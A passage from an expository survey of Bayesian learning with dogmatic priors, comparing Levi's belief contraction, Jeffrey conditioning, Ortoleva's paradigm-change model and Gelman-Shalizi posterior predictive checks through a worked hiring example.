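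It is still unclear how much convergence remains without countable additivity. In 2021 Michael Nielsen published a theorem meant to state exactly when a believer's errors shrink at a common pace, outside a set of cases with as small a probability as one likes. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth...*, prove that his two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They construct a believer who meets both and converges with probability one, but whose errors do not shrink at a common pace in this sense. They also show that some believers who violate countable additivity do converge at a common pace.

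Weatherson accepts Belot's argument against people who have a single prior, but thinks it does not apply as neatly to people who represent their opinions by a set of priors. Such people can be modest, and how much they learn depends on which priors are in the set. If the set includes both the ordinary employer's prior and the one that excludes small gaps, the estimates still run from −0.2 to −5.1 after samples of 1,000 people from each group show no difference, and larger samples never close that range.

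For group means, the charge of arrogance is less serious than it sounds. Belot grants that an open prior leads to the truth when a chance process has finitely many outcomes, as when each member of a group either has a trait or lacks it. An employer with such a prior is right to expect to learn the share of the group with the trait, provided her sample is random and the records are accurate. If she is arrogant, it is because she is certain of those conditions, and she could be wrong about them even if her observations don't form an unusual sequence.

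### Giving up a certainty

Once someone has given the truth a probability of zero, only a change of belief that does not follow Bayes' rule can raise that probability. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have described several such changes.

In Isaac Levi's view, set out in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), a person judges what is possible by her certainties, so while she holds them she sees no chance that they are false. But he denies that she must therefore keep them. She may have to give one up because she has run into a contradiction, or she may suspend one to consider a rival theory fairly. The employer's scores are very improbable if her belief is true, but they do not contradict it, so she needs the second kind of reason. She would have one if, for example, a colleague said that the groups are equal and had a theory that explained the scores much better.

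To hear him out, she drops the assumption that the gap is at least five points, keeps the scores, and asks what prior she would have had without the assumption. If that prior is flat from −20 to 20, then after 1,000 people from each group her belief is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.67. She uses Bayes' rule to update the new prior on the scores, but the rule does not determine when she should drop the assumption, and her old posterior no longer determines her new one. She also needs to decide in advance which prior goes with each smaller set of certainties. And the probabilities she holds before dropping the assumption give her no reason to expect any benefit from hearing him out.

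Richard Jeffrey wanted to avoid certainties altogether, even about evidence. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965) he considers experiences that change a person's probabilities without making her sure of anything, like seeing the colour of a cloth by candlelight. If the experience moves the probabilities of the possible observations E₁, E₂ and so on to new values, the new probability of any claim A is

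new P(A) = P(A given E₁) × new P(E₁) + P(A given E₂) × new P(E₂) + …

Jeffrey's rule allows an employer to treat a smudged score sheet as 80% likely to read 110 and 20% likely to read 170, and to change her mind about it later. The rule cannot correct a dogmatic prior. If a hypothesis had probability zero, it also has probability zero given each observation she thought possible, so the weighted sum that gives its new probability is zero. Jeffrey's rejection of certainties therefore has to begin with the prior. Unlike ordinary updating, his rule can also leave a person with different beliefs depending on the order of two experiences, because the later one sets the final probabilities of whatever it bears on.

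Pietro Ortoleva's "Modeling the Change of Paradigm" (2012) describes a person who changes her prior when the data surprise her too much. She has probabilities over several priors and works with the one she finds most plausible. If the news had more than some threshold probability under that prior, she follows Bayes' rule. Otherwise, she uses the news to update her probabilities over all the priors and adopts the one that is now most plausible.

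Suppose the employer gives 99% probability to the flat prior from −20 to −5 and 1% to the ordinary employer's bell curve, and her threshold is one in a thousand. She samples 1,000 people from each group and finds a difference of 0, to the nearest point. That result had a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the flat prior, which is below her threshold, and 1.1% under the bell curve. She therefore goes back to her list, finds that the bell curve is now nearly two billion times more probable than the flat prior, and moves to an estimate of −0.2.

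Her conclusion now depends on how the scores reach her. If they come in batches of ten from each group, every batch shows a difference of 0 to the nearest point, and she judges each batch by her latest belief, then no batch has a probability below about 1.5%. She therefore never reaches the threshold, and after 100 batches her estimate is −5.1. To avoid this, she has to keep the original prior and test the whole record against it. Changing her prior after a surprise also makes her abandon her plans. Before the data arrive, she would accept bets that apply only after a surprise, with prices set by the flat prior, but after the surprise she would pay to get out of them.

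### Checking the model against the data

In "Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics" (2013), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi write that many applied statisticians fit a model by Bayes' rule, use it to simulate new data, and check how the simulated data differ from the real data. If the differences are large, the statisticians change the model. On this view the prior is a testable assumption, like the rest of the model, and statisticians can use it without believing it.

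The check compares the observed difference of 0 with the difference the employer would expect from the most favourable value she permits, and the gap is five points.

| People per group | Standard error of the difference | Distance from −5 to 0, in standard errors | Chance of a difference of 0 or above if the gap is −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 23% |
| 100 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 7.5 | one in 20 trillion |

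A full check, which simulates from all the values that remain plausible to her, roughly halves the last figure. With ten people from each group, she would notice nothing wrong. With 100 she should be worried, and with 1,000 anyone who ran the check would have to give up the model. Bayes' rule only compares the values she permitted with one another, whereas the check tests whether any of them fits the data.

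The check also flags the stubborn employer. After 1,000 people from each group, her estimate is −6.4, and the observed difference is about eight standard errors from her prediction. The check does not show whether she will eventually reach the truth.

Other mistakes show up only in the right comparison. The employer whose agency sent her only the upper half of group A comes to believe in a gap of 12 points, and her model then predicts the averages perfectly. She would catch the error by comparing the spread of the scores in her sample from A, about 9, with the 15 she assumed. The reader of the Recruitment study would find no discrepancy, because her model predicts that evaluators will rate 30% of women as talented, and they do, whether the true share of talented women is 30% or 56%. An employer who no longer hires from a group has no new data to check.

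Under Gelman and Shalizi's method, a person does not rely on one prior, updated by one rule, from her first opinion to her last. She uses the data to fit a model and then to test it, without assigning a probability to the whole model being wrong. The test does not identify which model should come next. If the employer is truly certain that the gap is at least five points, however, she should conclude that a coincidence with a probability of one in 20 trillion has occurred. She will change the model only if her certainty was an assumption that she was willing to drop.
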